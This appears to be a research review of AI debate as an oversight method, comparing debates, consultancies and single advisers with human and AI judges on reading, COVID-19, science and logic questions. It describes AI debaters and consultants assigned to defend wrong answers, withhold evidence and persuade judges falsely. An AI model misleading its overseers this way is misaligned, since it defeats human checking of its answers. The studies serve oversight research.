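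| Cause of the wrong verdict | Debates, Michael | Consultancies, Michael | Debates, Khan | Consultancies, Khan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The side with the right answer used the evidence poorly | 46% | 20% | 67% | 13% |
| The judge overlooked an argument or evidence | 38% | 20% | 25% | 11% |
| The judge followed a false intuition | 29% | 24% | 5% | 3% |
| The side with the right answer failed to respond to its opponent | 21% | 0% | 26% | – |
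| The judge stopped after one round | 25% | 8% | – | – |
| The judge stopped straight after changing sides | 8% | 4% | – | – |
| The judge could not get key evidence out of a dishonest consultant | – | 52% | – | 74% |

In consultancies, the usual problem was that the consultant withheld evidence. Judges asked for it but often didn't get it, and they couldn't tell whether a consultant was hiding a passage or had nothing to hide. An opponent largely solves this problem, but only if they find the right passage. In Khan and colleagues' debates, the debater with the right answer often failed to quote a line from the story that would have settled the question.

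Stopping too early contributed to a third of the wrong verdicts in Michael and colleagues' debates. Some judges decided after a single round, before either debater had answered the other. Others changed their minds and ended the debate at once, so nobody could challenge the new reasoning. The researchers suggest making judges wait at least one more round in both situations. Khan and colleagues avoided the problem by fixing the number of rounds at three.

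### Which rules made a difference

Michael and colleagues name three changes that might explain why they found a benefit and Parrish and colleagues didn't: they hid the text from the judge, let the judge ask questions and didn't fix the number of rounds. Later experiments cast doubt on two of these explanations.

Khan and colleagues ran every kind of session with and without questions from the judge, and human judges were equally accurate in debates either way. This surprised the researchers, since questions should let judges steer the debate towards whatever they are unsure about. Questions may still be worth allowing when a judge doesn't understand the dispute, which is why Michael and colleagues introduced them.

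Extra rounds have not helped much either. Khan and colleagues' judges were most accurate after one or two rounds, and the weaker ones got worse after that. Kenton and colleagues found no significant difference between one round and three. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), in which a model learned to debate by arguing against copies of itself, reports equal accuracy after one turn and two. All of these judges were AI models. The only direct test with people is the two-turn experiment, where judges could read the story. Nobody has shown that human judges who cannot see the text would do as well after a single round, and the judges who stopped too early are a reason to allow at least one reply.

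The hidden text is therefore the most likely explanation. Judges who can't read the text have only the debaters' quotations as evidence, while debaters can add little for judges who can look things up, beyond pointing them to the right page.

The quotations also seem to matter more than the arguments around them. When Khan and colleagues tested an AI judge, it did best with quotations alone, less well with both quotations and arguments, and worst with arguments alone, because dishonest debaters could then make things up more easily. The arguments helped the wrong side more than the right one. Khan and colleagues didn't repeat this test with people, but 81% of the human judges who filled in a feedback form said they relied mostly on quotations. In the 2022 experiment with a readable story, the passages also helped but the arguments did not.

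Opposition still matters because it gives the judge evidence from both sides. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* separates this benefit from that of rebuttal through a comparison called double consultancy, in which two speakers defend opposite answers but never respond to each other.

| What the AI judge heard | Right on easier questions | Right on harder questions |
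|---|---|---|
| One consultant | 73.5% | 56.7% |
| Two consultants who did not respond to each other | 82.2% | 62.0% |
| A debate | 82.5% | 65.7% |

On the easier questions, nearly all of the gain came from hearing a second side. On the harder ones, the debate added another 3.7 points, possibly because rebuttal helped.

Equal length limits prevent a debater from gaining an advantage by writing more than its opponent. In the single-turn experiment, every ten extra words made people about 1.2 percentage points more likely to choose the answer that an argument supported. If the effect continued at the same rate, 100 extra words would add about 12 points. Khan and colleagues' AI judge also preferred longer arguments, even when they were worse. The limits don't need to be very tight, since more than half of the human judges who gave feedback found longer arguments easier to judge.

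Kenton and colleagues found no significant difference between simultaneous and alternating turns, even though whoever speaks second in an alternating debate gets the last word. Some of their AI judges favoured an answer because of its position in the transcript. Running each debate in both orders didn't improve accuracy, so the researchers recommend randomising the position.

In Kenton and colleagues' open debates, one debater chose its side first and picked the right answer between 71% and 88% of the time, depending on the kind of task. Compared with judges working with a consultant that had chosen its own side, judges in these debates were somewhat less likely to accept a correct choice but much more likely to notice a wrong one. An organiser who expects the AI system to be right nearly always may therefore lose accuracy by adding an opponent, while one who mainly fears undetected errors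 has more to gain.

### Why more persuasive debaters led to better verdicts

Khan and colleagues also found that judges were more accurate when the debaters were more persuasive. They built 20 debaters from four language models, varying how many drafts each one wrote and whether it revised them. The debaters then competed in a tournament with an AI judge. As in chess, the results gave each debater a rating, which predicts how often it will beat an opponent:

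expected share of wins = 1 / (1 + 10^((opponent's rating − own rating) / 400))

Debaters were more persuasive when they defended the right answer, and this advantage was larger for debaters with higher ratings. When each debater argued against a copy of itself, the AI judge was more accurate if the pair had a higher rating. But with consultants, the judge was less accurate when the consultants were more persuasive.

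Human judges were also less accurate with two weaker debaters, built on Claude 2.1 and GPT-3.5, than in any of the GPT-4 experiments, where accuracy in debates without judge questions ranged from 86% to 92%. But they did about equally well with both weaker debaters, even though the AI judges had rated the two very differently. What persuades an AI judge may therefore be a poor guide to what persuades people.

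This is good evidence that debate can turn extra skill into better verdicts, but it doesn't show that persuasion is harmless. The accuracy test raised both sides' skill equally, and the result could have been very different if it had raised only one side's. The debater used in the main experiment had a rating of 141, and the one built on GPT-3.5 had −60, so the formula predicts that the stronger debater would win 76% of their debates. That average includes debates in which it defends the wrong answer, and it would have to win 52% of those even if it won every debate in which it defended the right one.

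The experiment also gave debaters little room to persuade without evidence. The stronger debaters used more and longer verified quotations, so a good part of their persuasiveness came from information the judge needed. The word limit kept debaters from winning by writing more. Khan and colleagues limit their findings to debates with verified evidence. They add that developers had trained all these models to be honest, and it's unclear whether debate would work as well with models that are skilled at deception.

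The pattern was weaker when Kenton and colleagues tested other tasks. Stronger debaters led to slightly more accurate verdicts when the judge couldn't see the source text, but the debaters' strength made little difference to accuracy when nothing was hidden.

### When nothing is hidden

Debaters can have an advantage over a judge because they have information the judge lacks, or because they are more skilled, for example at mathematics or at spotting a bug in a program the judge can also see. Kenton and colleagues tested both situations with AI judges on nine tasks. The debaters were copies of Gemini 1.5 Pro, and the judges ranged from a much weaker model to Gemini 1.5 Pro itself.

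On the three tasks with a hidden article, judges did better with a debate than when answering alone, except for the weakest judge. Giving judges the article worked better than debate, even for weak judges. An organiser who can show the judge the evidence should therefore do that first.

The benefit mostly disappeared on the other six tasks, which covered subjects including mathematics, logic, science and general knowledge. On the five text-only tasks, one middling judge did slightly better after a debate than alone, and another showed no significant difference. The weakest judge did worse after a debate, as did Gemini 1.5 Pro when it judged copies of itself. Debate still beat consultancy, so comparing debate only with consultancy can be misleading.

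The researchers examined 12 logic problems that their strongest judge got wrong after a debate. In 11 of them, the judge had made a logical error. The losing debater had often pointed out the flaw in its opponent's argument, but the judge didn't use that criticism. Revealing a hidden passage can help almost any judge who can read, while pointing out a faulty inference helps only a judge who can see that it is faulty.

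Later results with stronger models differ somewhat. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) used 976 programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles. One model proposed a solution, and a second copy of that model, the critic, was free to agree or disagree. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was correct. For comparison, the proposer also defended its solution to the judge without a critic. This was a fairer comparison than ordinary consultancy because the proposer had chosen its own answer.

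The researchers scored judges by macro-F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that weights performance on correct and incorrect solutions equally, so a judge who approves everything scores badly. Adding the critic raised the score by 7 to 16 percentage points for three of five pairs of models and made no difference for the other two. In the three pairs that improved, judges approved fewer wrong solutions without rejecting many more right ones. For example, a critic could name an input on which a program fails, and the judge could then work through that input.

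Two conditions separated the successful pairs from the others. The critic had to be better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge had to check what the critic said. In the successful pairs, judges did some checking of their own in 78% to 100% of the correct verdicts the researchers reviewed. In one of the unsuccessful pairs, that rate fell from at least 67% without a critic to at most 31% with one, as the judge began summarising the disagreement instead of looking into it. The researchers caution that five pairs are too few to establish a rule, but both conditions are easy to test in advance on problems with known answers.

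Rebuttals again made little difference. In 94% to 99% of cases, judges who saw only the solution and the critic's opening statement reached the same verdict as those who saw the full debate. For a single decision about something the judge can check, one independent critique may be enough, and it takes less work than a debate.

AI judges may also be a poor guide to how people judge debates when the debaters have no extra information. Carro and colleagues gave human and AI judges the same kind of debates, with Claude Opus 4.5 arguing both sides and no hidden text. The human judges were not experts in the subjects, and the debaters' only advantage was greater capability. People still corrected their judgements through debate, while weaker AI judges did not.

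## Choosing the judges: what prior beliefs do to the verdict

Judges in the reading-comprehension experiments usually had no opinion before the debate, because they had never seen the story. But a person who asks whether a vaccine is safe or a diet works often already has an answer in mind. If such judges believe whichever debater agrees with them, the other debater will change few verdicts, however good its arguments are.

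### How people weigh evidence they disagree with

The worry goes back to an experiment by Lord, Ross and Lepper (1979), reported in *Biased Assimilation and Attitude Polarization*. They recruited 48 undergraduates, some who supported the death penalty and some who opposed it, and showed them two supposed studies of whether it deters crime. One study seemed to confirm what the student already believed, and the other seemed to contradict it.

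Students on both sides rated the results and methods that supported their own view as more convincing, and they reported that their beliefs shifted accordingly as they read. Lord and colleagues call this biased assimilation, in which people accept welcome evidence at face value but examine unwelcome evidence critically. Because the two sides welcome different evidence, reading the same mixed evidence can push them further apart, which is known as attitude polarisation. The judge of a debate is in much the same position, because they hear a case for each side and can find fault with either.

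Later studies supported the biased reading of evidence (biased assimilation) more firmly than polarisation. Miller, McHoskey and colleagues (1993) ran four studies using essays on two controversial issues. Biased assimilation was substantial and correlated with the attitude change people reported. On capital punishment, these self-reports showed polarisation, which was generally stronger among people with extreme attitudes. *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes* (1996) distinguishes two changes that are both called polarisation. Some people move from a moderate position to a more extreme one, while others move from neutral to moderate, which is closer to forming an opinion than to hardening one. Mixed evidence made some people more extreme, but not often. An organiser should therefore expect judges to be harder on the debater they disagree with, but need not expect most of them to leave the debate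 more extreme.

*Considering the opposite* (Lord, Lepper and Preston, 1984) proposes a remedy for bias that resembles debate. It argues that several biases arise because people fail to consider possibilities that conflict with their current beliefs, so leading people to consider the opposite should make them less biased. An opposing debater partly does this by presenting the other case to the judge. But the students in the 1979 experiment had also seen the other case, so a judge can hear an opposing argument without seriously considering it.

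Treating unwelcome evidence more strictly can be reasonable, because someone with good grounds for a belief should want strong evidence before giving it up. The death penalty experiment also had no right answer to check the students' judgments against. To find out whether prior beliefs lead judges to wrong verdicts, researchers need questions with known answers and a record of what each judge thought before the debate. Two experiments with AI debaters and human judges have both.

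### Judges with mainstream and sceptical views about COVID-19

Rahman and colleagues surveyed 650 people in the United States and kept 68 as judges. Half held mainstream views about COVID-19, and the other half were sceptics, who believed that the virus was man-made and that vaccines and masks were ineffective.

The judges assessed claims from a set of 121 that experts had checked against scientific articles. One claim was that men often have higher levels of antibodies than women after exposure to the virus, and another was that hydroxychloroquine consistently helps patients in hospital. Judges first said whether the claim was true and how confident they were. They then went through three rounds with either two debaters or one consultant, with the chance to ask questions in each round, and answered again.

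GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, played both debaters and the consultant. The researchers supplied it with web sources for each claim, including unreliable ones that supported the false side. Judges saw only what the agents cited. The agents had no information about the judges' beliefs about COVID-19, so they could not tailor their arguments to them.

The researchers analysed 448 debates and 448 consultancies, each lasting about 11 minutes. The last two columns below, derived from the shares of judges who changed their answers, show how many of the judges who started out right ended up wrong, and how many of those who started out wrong ended up right.

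| Judges and format | Right before | Right after | Right answers lost | Wrong answers corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mainstream, debate | 64.2% | 71.1% | 13% | 43% |
| Mainstream, consultancy | 63.4% | 55.9% | 36% | 42% |
| Sceptical, debate | 62.0% | 69.0% | 17% | 46% |
| Sceptical, consultancy | 59.3% | 64.3% | 25% | 49% |

Overall, judges were right 70.1% of the time after debates and 60.0% after consultancies, a significant difference. The gap was 15.2 percentage points among judges with mainstream views and 4.7 points among sceptics, where it was not significant (p = 0.2). One caption in the paper gives the sceptics' result as significant, but with about 220 sessions in each format, a gap of that size could easily arise by chance.

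Both groups gained about seven points from debate, so these results don't show that it works better for people with mainstream views. The difference between the groups comes from consultancy, after which mainstream judges did worse than before and sceptics did somewhat better. The researchers also tested whether the advantage of debate depended on the judge's views, but the result was inconclusive (p = 0.13).

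Sceptics began only two points behind the other group, so debate did not bring two unequal groups together, although the paper's description of debate as "equalizing" their performance might suggest that it did. A person can trust masks and still misjudge a claim about how cloth masks compare with surgical ones, so general views about the pandemic did little to predict who would get a particular claim right. The experiment shows that debate can help people with either outlook, but it is weaker evidence about judges whose outlook leads them to the wrong answer.

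The comparison with consultancy has another weakness, because the judges in the debates were more practised and probably more careful. All 68 judges did the consultancies first, and the researchers then chose 51 of them for the debates, favouring those who had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well. Starting accuracy was similar in both formats, so the debate judges did not know more about the claims, but they may have been better at weighing arguments. Some of the ten-point advantage may come from this selection. The seven-point gain during the debates does not depend on the comparison, although less careful judges might have gained less.

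Rahman and colleagues added claims about climate change in the version of the study they published at NeurIPS, a machine learning conference. They reported that debate had an advantage over consultancy of 4 to 10 points across the two subjects. The COVID-19 result is the upper end of that range, so the advantage on climate claims was probably closer to 4 points.

### Strong beliefs and misplaced confidence

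Judges' confidence in their first answer mattered more than which group they belonged to. Rahman and colleagues divided the judges by how confident they were before the exchange.

| Confidence before the exchange | Wrong answers corrected, debate | Wrong answers corrected, consultancy | Right answers lost, debate | Right answers lost, consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low (0–40%) | 61.5% | 53.6% | 11.8% | 40.7% |
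| Moderate (40–70%) | 50.0% | 46.5% | 20.2% | 35.6% |
| Strong (70–100%) | 33.3% | 41.9% | 13.1% | 26.7% |

Judges in debates corrected most of the wrong answers they held with low confidence, but only a third of those they held strongly. Biased assimilation would produce this pattern, although it could also arise if confident judges tended to be wrong about harder claims. At every level of confidence, judges gave up far fewer right answers in debates than in consultancies, a statistically significant difference, but there was no statistically significant difference in how many wrong answers they corrected.

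Debate also improved the match between judges' confidence and their accuracy. The average Brier score, where lower is better, fell from 0.272 before the debates to 0.231 after them. In consultancies it worsened from 0.266 to 0.335. Judges with mainstream views who stayed wrong throughout a consultancy became about 20 points more confident in their answer.

Debate reduced this problem but did not remove it. Judges with mainstream views who stayed wrong throughout a debate still became about ten points more confident. Judges were overconfident overall after both formats, especially when they reported more than 80% confidence. A judge who still holds the wrong answer after hearing both sides may therefore be less willing to check it than before.

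### Judges selected for a false belief

Carro and colleagues designed their experiments around judges who start with false beliefs. They chose ten scientific and technological developments that many people know little about, such as supersonic aircraft, exoplanets and mirror-image versions of biological molecules. For each, they wrote a true and a false general statement, then pairs of more specific statements that fit them. For example, a person who believes that nobody has built a reliable supersonic aircraft is more likely to accept that the United States only funded research into supersonic travel in the 1970s. In fact, it banned supersonic passenger flights, which restricted a market that already existed.

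Participants first chose between the two general statements. The researchers used these answers to form groups in which roughly half the judges held the true general belief and half the false one, dropping some participants at random where the numbers were too uneven. Judges then chose between two specific statements, gave their confidence from 0 to 100, read a debate or took part in a consultancy, and chose again. Claude Opus 4.5 argued for three rounds, with at most 100 words per turn. Each participant judged only one exchange, so practice could not affect the results as it may have in the COVID-19 experiment.

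The paper's five experiments with people had 507 participants in total. The figures below come from the two experiments in which judges decided alone and answered the same question before and after.

| Judges and format | Number of judges | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|---|
| True general belief, debate | 47 | 61.7% | 70.2% |
| False general belief, debate | 45 | 20.0% | 44.4% |
| All judges, debate | 92 | 41.3% | 57.6% |
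| True general belief, consultancy | 48 | 60.4% | 58.3% |
| False general belief, consultancy | 32 | 37.5% | 34.4% |
| All judges, consultancy | 80 | 51.3% | 48.8% |

The 16-point gain in accuracy after debates was significant (p = 0.028), and the small loss after consultancies was not. But the gain brought the judges in the debates, as a group, only modestly above the 50% they would have scored by guessing between the two options. They started below 50% because nearly half of them held a false general belief that pointed to the wrong answer. With 92 judges, the true accuracy after debate could plausibly lie anywhere between about 47% and 67%.

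Judges in the debates also started ten points lower than those in the consultancies, mainly because the ones with false general beliefs happened to do much worse on the specific questions. This left the debate judges with more wrong answers to correct. But the debates must have contributed something, because judges who were just guessing again would have abandoned right answers at about the same rate as wrong ones. Of the 54 who started out wrong, 19 changed to the right answer, while only 4 of the 38 who started out right changed to the wrong one.

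It is less certain that debate did better than consultancy, though the evidence leans that way. The gain in debates was significant and the loss in consultancies was not, but this doesn't show that the two groups differed significantly. After the exchange, 53 of 92 judges were right in debates and 39 of 80 in consultancies, and a simple test on those counts gives a p-value of about 0.25. Comparing how much each group changed gives a p-value of about 0.03, before correcting for the many comparisons in the study.

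Debates and consultancies again differed most clearly in how often judges switched from a right answer to a wrong one. In consultancies, 18 of the 41 judges who started out right ended up wrong, compared with 4 of 38 in debates. Judges who started out wrong were no more likely to correct themselves in debates than in consultancies.

### Whether a correction reaches related questions

A judge might learn from a debate which of two statements is true but keep the mistaken belief that led them to the wrong one. To test this, Carro and colleagues gave another 89 people a debate about one question and then asked them a different question on the same topic. After a debate about American policy on supersonic flight, for example, the new question might be whether an accident in 2000 involved a commercial supersonic flight or a test flight that showed such aircraft were not feasible. Someone who now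 accepts that supersonic airliners existed should find the commercial flight more plausible.

These judges were right 50.6% of the time on the question before the debate and 58.4% on the new question after it. The second figure was not significantly above chance. Accuracy rose from 31.3% to 47.9% among judges with a false general belief and fell from 73.2% to 70.7% among those with a true one.

The researchers suggest that the benefit of debate carries over to related questions, because judges ended up about equally accurate whether they answered the question debated or a related one. The evidence for this is weak. The margin of error runs from 13 points worse on the related question to 15 points better, so judges may have done much worse on it. Judges who answered a related question also started nine points higher, so they improved less. Some of the benefit may still carry over, but if an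 organiser needs a judge to be right about a related question, it would be safer to ask that question directly.

### How far to trust a confident judge

Judges' average confidence rose from 57 to 73 in consultancies, while accuracy slipped, and from 58 to 68 in debates, while accuracy improved. A rise in confidence is therefore not, by itself, evidence that a judge has learned anything.

Judges who were more confident after a debate were more often right. In Carro and colleagues' experiments, verdicts given with confidence of at least 85 were right 75% of the time, but they made up only 27.6% of all verdicts. With a threshold of 75, accuracy was just one percentage point lower. An organiser could accept the verdicts that meet such a threshold and send the rest for further checking, but most verdicts would need checking.

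A confidence threshold chosen for one group of judges may also be misleading for another. Judges who began with a false general belief reported an average confidence of 70 after the debate, although only 44% were right. Those who began with a true belief reported 66, and 70% were right. Before relying on judges' confidence, an organiser should check how well it matches their accuracy, using questions with known answers and judges with different beliefs about the subject.

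### Using AI models to imitate people with prior beliefs

Recruiting people with particular beliefs takes time. Both research groups also tried giving such beliefs to AI judges, which would be more convenient. Rahman and colleagues told GPT-4o to judge as a particular person would, supplying that person's age, education, politics and views on COVID-19. These AI judges were right in up to 78.5% of debates, compared with 70.1% for the human judges.

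AI judges given a person's profile were more accurate than the human judges but did not imitate them well. They agreed with human verdicts 66.1% of the time, slightly less often than AI judges without a profile (67.9%). Two judges who are right 78.5% and 70.1% of the time would agree in about 61% of cases even if their errors were independent. The profiles therefore did little to help predict which debates would mislead a particular person.

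When Carro and colleagues gave AI judges a true or a false general belief, debate moved some of them further towards that belief. With the true belief in its instructions, Claude Sonnet 4 was right 91.4% of the time before a debate and 93.4% after it. With the false belief, its accuracy fell from 13.1% to 8.1%. These changes could have been due to chance, but changes in the same directions were larger and statistically significant when the final question was a related one. GPT-5.2 showed the same pattern more strongly. With a false belief, its accuracy fell from 16.7% to 5.6% after debates, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's rose from 3.5% to 20.2%.

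Human judges with false beliefs improved, so an organiser who had tested the debates only on Claude Sonnet 4 or GPT-5.2 would have drawn the wrong conclusion about people. The instructions may partly explain the difference. The models were told to answer from the assigned point of view but to revise it if the debate gave strong enough reasons, and a model might keep to the assigned view instead of weighing the arguments. The difference is also a concern for training, where AI models are supposed to stand in for human judges.

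### Debate as a way of presenting controversial issues

People sometimes want to explore an issue without giving a verdict. Carro and colleagues summarise an experiment by Shi and colleagues (2024), *Argumentative Experience*, in which AI personas with different views debated controversial issues in front of human participants. The aim was to reduce confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that supports what one already believes. The debates shifted people's beliefs no more than a traditional presentation of retrieved information did, but they had a buffering effect on people with a strong tendency towards bias.

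Similarly, in the tavern brawl experiment of 1972, a second speaker made a significant difference only to students who already expected guilt. Opposition may therefore matter most to people who lean heavily to one side, and an average over all participants could hide the benefit. But neither experiment shows that the people it affected ended up closer to the truth. When a controversial issue has no agreed answer, a larger change of mind isn't necessarily an improvement.

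### More accurate without being impartial

Debate did not make judges impartial in either of the experiments with known answers. The table shows how often judges were right at the end, grouped by whether they were right at the start.

| Experiment and format | Right at the end, if right at the start | Right at the end, if wrong at the start | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues, debate | 85% | 45% | 40 points |
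| Rahman and colleagues, consultancy | 69% | 46% | 23 points |
| Carro and colleagues, debate | 89% | 35% | 54 points |
| Carro and colleagues, consultancy | 56% | 41% | 15 points |

Judges' final answers depended more on their initial answers after debates than after consultancies. Some of this dependence is reasonable, since many judges who started out right presumably knew something relevant. But judges who started out wrong were still wrong more than half the time after hearing a full case for the right answer.

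A likely explanation is that a debate always includes someone who defends the judge's first answer. If that answer is right, this debater can rebut the misleading case against it, which a judge facing a dishonest consultant has to do alone. But a judge whose first answer is wrong also hears reasons to keep it. Debate therefore makes judges less biased only in a limited sense. It protects correct beliefs much better than consultancy does, and it corrects false ones some of the time, about as often as consultancy does.

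This has a consequence for choosing judges. Let p be the share of judges who start out right, c the share of wrong answers that debate corrects, and h the share of right answers that it turns wrong. Then

change in accuracy = (1 − p) × c − p × h

Debate raises accuracy only if p, the share of judges who start out right, is below c / (c + h), where c is the share of initially wrong judges who switch to the right answer and h is the share of initially right judges who switch to the wrong one. In the COVID-19 debates, c was about 45% and h about 15%, so the break-even point was 75%. At those rates, a group that starts out 60% right would end up 69% right, but one that starts out 90% right would fall to 81%. Carro and colleagues' debates had a break-even point of about 77%.

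Well-informed judges are probably harder to mislead, so the real break-even point for them may be higher. No experiment has tested this with human experts, and results from AI judges without assigned beliefs are mixed. In Carro and colleagues' tests, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.8% to 90.4% after debates, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, although the fall was not quite significant. An organiser whose judges are already right most of the time should measure both rates on questions with known answers before assuming that a debate will help them.

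On an open question, the organiser can't select judges who hold the right belief, because nobody knows yet which belief is right. It is still worth asking judges for an answer and a confidence rating before the debate, to see whether they lean to one side and how firmly. If there is a choice, judges without a firm opinion seem preferable. In the COVID-19 experiment, debate corrected about three in five of these judges' wrong answers, compared with one in three among judges who felt sure. Carro and colleagues also found larger gains among less confident judges, but the difference was only about four points and could be due to chance.

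## Comparing two opposing agents with one ordinary adviser

Most of the results so far compare debate with consultancy. But the usual alternative to debate is an ordinary adviser, a single AI system that gives the answer it rates most likely and explains why. Such an adviser should be right more often than a consultant.

### Why beating consultancy is a weak test

Consultancy is useful to experimenters because it gives them as many wrong answers to study as right ones, so a judge who accepts everything scores only 50%. But Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, point out that it leaves out an important real situation, in which people defer to a system because they know it is usually right. A method can also beat consultancy without improving on the answers the judge would give without help, as some of Kenton and colleagues' debates did.

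Rahman and colleagues report their consultancy results separately for right and wrong consultants, so readers can estimate how their judges would have done with a better adviser.

| Consultant's position | Sessions | Judges right afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Right, and the judge already agreed | 135 | 89.6% |
| Right, and the judge disagreed | 83 | 74.7% |
| Wrong, and the judge already agreed | 90 | 18.9% |
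| Wrong, and the judge disagreed | 140 | 49.3% |

Pooling the rows, judges were right in 183 of 218 sessions with a correct consultant (84%) and in 86 of 230 sessions with a wrong one (37%). Suppose they reacted in the same way to an adviser that is right with probability p. Their accuracy, in per cent, would be

84p + 37(1 − p) = 37 + 47p

Judges were right 70% of the time after debates. The table compares that figure with the estimate for an adviser and with the accuracy of someone who accepts every answer from the adviser.

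| How often the adviser is right | Judge with the adviser (estimate) | Accepting every answer | Judge after a debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60% | 50% | 70% |
| 60% | 65% | 60% | 70% |
| 70% | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| 80% | 75% | 80% | 70% |
| 90% | 79% | 90% | 70% |

By this estimate, debate is the best of the three when the adviser is right less than 70% of the time, and the worst when the adviser is right more often. The break-even point is about 74% for judges with mainstream views on COVID-19, whom wrong consultants misled especially often, and about 63% for the sceptics.

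The estimate is rough. Judges would probably treat an adviser differently if they knew how reliable it was. They would have good reason to accept more answers from one that is right 90% of the time, so the estimate may be too low for very reliable advisers. An ordinary adviser's mistakes may also be harder to catch than a consultant's, because they would tend to be on difficult questions, where the judge is more likely to be wrong too. And a system that is right 90% of the time might argue better in a debate, which would change the last column.

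Even so, two experiments with more realistic advisers produced similar figures. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) showed people ChatGPT's explanations of whether factual claims were true. ChatGPT's verdicts were right 78% of the time. Recchia and colleagues let people question a language model about problems in law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. They told participants that the model was right most of the time but not always, and its own answer was right for three of the four problems each person received.

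| Experiment | How often the adviser was right | Judges right when the adviser was right | Judges right when the adviser was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues, consultancy | 49% | 84% | 37% |
| Si and colleagues | 78% | 87% | 35% |
| Recchia and colleagues | 75% | 82% | 38% |

The last row comes from the totals that Recchia and colleagues report. Each of their 192 participants faced one problem that the model got wrong, and 72 of them solved it. Half of the participants had also read arguments for both answers, so the row does not show results for an ordinary adviser alone. The three experiments used different questions, and some of the similarity between their results may be due to chance. But people seem to accept about three in five of an adviser's wrong answers even when the adviser is usually right.

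### What it costs to doubt a good adviser

Accepting an AI system's answer when it is right can be called useful reliance. An opposing argument may reduce over-reliance, but it may also talk people out of right answers. For a question with two possible answers, a judge's accuracy depends on both:

accuracy = p × u + (1 − p) × (1 − o)

Here p is how often the adviser is right, u is the share of its right answers that the judge accepts, and o is the share of its wrong answers that the judge accepts. If an opposing argument lowers both u and o, accuracy improves only if

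(fall in o) / (fall in u) > p / (1 − p)

The more accurate the adviser, the more selective people's doubts have to be to improve their decisions. If the adviser is right 60% of the time, over-reliance has to fall by more than 1.5 points for each point of useful reliance lost. At 75% accuracy, it has to fall by more than three points, and at 90% by more than nine.

In the COVID-19 experiment, judges were right 14 percentage points less often after a debate than after hearing a correct consultant, and 33 points more often than after hearing a wrong one. The second difference is about 2.4 times the first, so debate and a single consultant would lead to equally accurate judgments if the consultant were right about 70% of the time.

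### What one adviser's reasons do

In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) tested whether an ordinary adviser's reasons help people tell good answers from bad ones. They asked 320 people to predict whether somebody earned above a certain income or whether a student would pass a class. Everyone saw a prediction from GPT-4o, and three-quarters also saw an explanation in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style.

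People followed the AI's predictions significantly more often when these came with a neutral explanation, but none of the explanations made people more accurate. In an exploratory analysis, people who saw no explanations followed right predictions more often than wrong ones. Explanations led people to follow wrong predictions more often too, by at least as much as right ones, which may be why accuracy didn't improve. Only 27% of all participants were more accurate than the AI predictions they received, so most would have done at least as well by accepting every prediction.

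Si and colleagues found a larger benefit on a harder task, but the same weakness. They used claims based on Wikipedia that people had written to fool others, such as "Only one spacecraft has visited the planet and Neptune has more than 13 moons." Five groups of 16 people each judged 20 claims. People who saw only the claims were right 59% of the time, compared with 74% for those who read a single ChatGPT explanation and 73% for those who read ten relevant Wikipedia paragraphs. Judging a claim took about one minute with the explanation and two and a half with the paragraphs.

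However, when ChatGPT was wrong, people who read its explanation were right only 35% of the time, compared with 49% for those with no help and 54% for those with the Wikipedia paragraphs. The people who read the explanation spent about as long on these claims as on the others. Many said the explanation looked convincing, especially when it quoted the paragraphs, or that they knew nothing about the topic and trusted the explanation.

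Accepting every ChatGPT verdict would have made people right 78% of the time, which none of these groups achieved. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in the conference version of *Confirmation Bias*, argue that researchers should test whether a method of checking an AI system beats deferring to it. They reanalysed an experiment by Bowman and colleagues in which people working with a language model did better than either alone. On factual questions, participants sent fewer messages when they ended up right (4.5 on average) than when wrong (5.6), and they did best when they asked the model nothing. They may have answered on their own when they knew the answer and deferred to the model when they didn't. This strategy works only while people know things the model doesn't, and it doesn't require them to notice any of the model's mistakes.

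More time for research did not solve the problem either. In their main experiment, Recchia and colleagues gave 106 freelancers about 20 minutes per question to check GPT-4's answers online. The freelancers were right 73% to 74% of the time, compared with 75% for GPT-4. On average, their research made them more confident in GPT-4's answers, including the wrong ones.

### Showing people arguments for both answers

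In the simplest kind of opposition, people see a case for each answer, with no replies. Si and colleagues tried this with another group, who saw two ChatGPT explanations for each claim, one arguing that it was true and the other that it was false. They compare this to a single-turn debate.

Seeing both explanations significantly reduced over-reliance, but it did not make people significantly more accurate than reading the Wikipedia paragraphs. This suggests that they also relied on ChatGPT less when it was right. If they had been as accurate as the single-explanation group when ChatGPT was right (87%) and as accurate as the Wikipedia group when it was wrong (54%), they would have been right about 80% of the time overall. But with 16 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a gain of a few points.

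ChatGPT also argued badly for some false answers. When it argued against the Neptune claim, it treated proposals for future missions as evidence that more than one spacecraft had already visited. It then said that having 14 known moons contradicts having more than 13. A reader who noticed either mistake could have dismissed that side, so a model that argues better for false answers might have helped people less.

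Reingold, Shen and Talati (2024), in *Dissenting Explanations*, took the opposing case from a second model that actually disagreed with the main one. They asked participants which of 20 hotel reviews were genuine and which were by writers who had seen only the hotel's name and website. The main model classified 87% of reviews correctly overall, and the second 79%. All 20 reviews came from the 10% on which the models disagreed, and the main model was wrong about eight of them.

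The 178 participants saw one of four things:

- the main model's prediction alone
- the prediction with the words that supported it highlighted
- the same, followed by the second model's opposite prediction and the words that supported that
- the prediction with the words for and against it highlighted, all taken from the main model

People who saw the second model's case accepted significantly fewer wrong predictions than those who saw one side (p < 0.001) or the main model's own evidence for and against (p = 0.009). Hearing that another model disagreed therefore seems to make more difference than seeing pros and cons from a single model.

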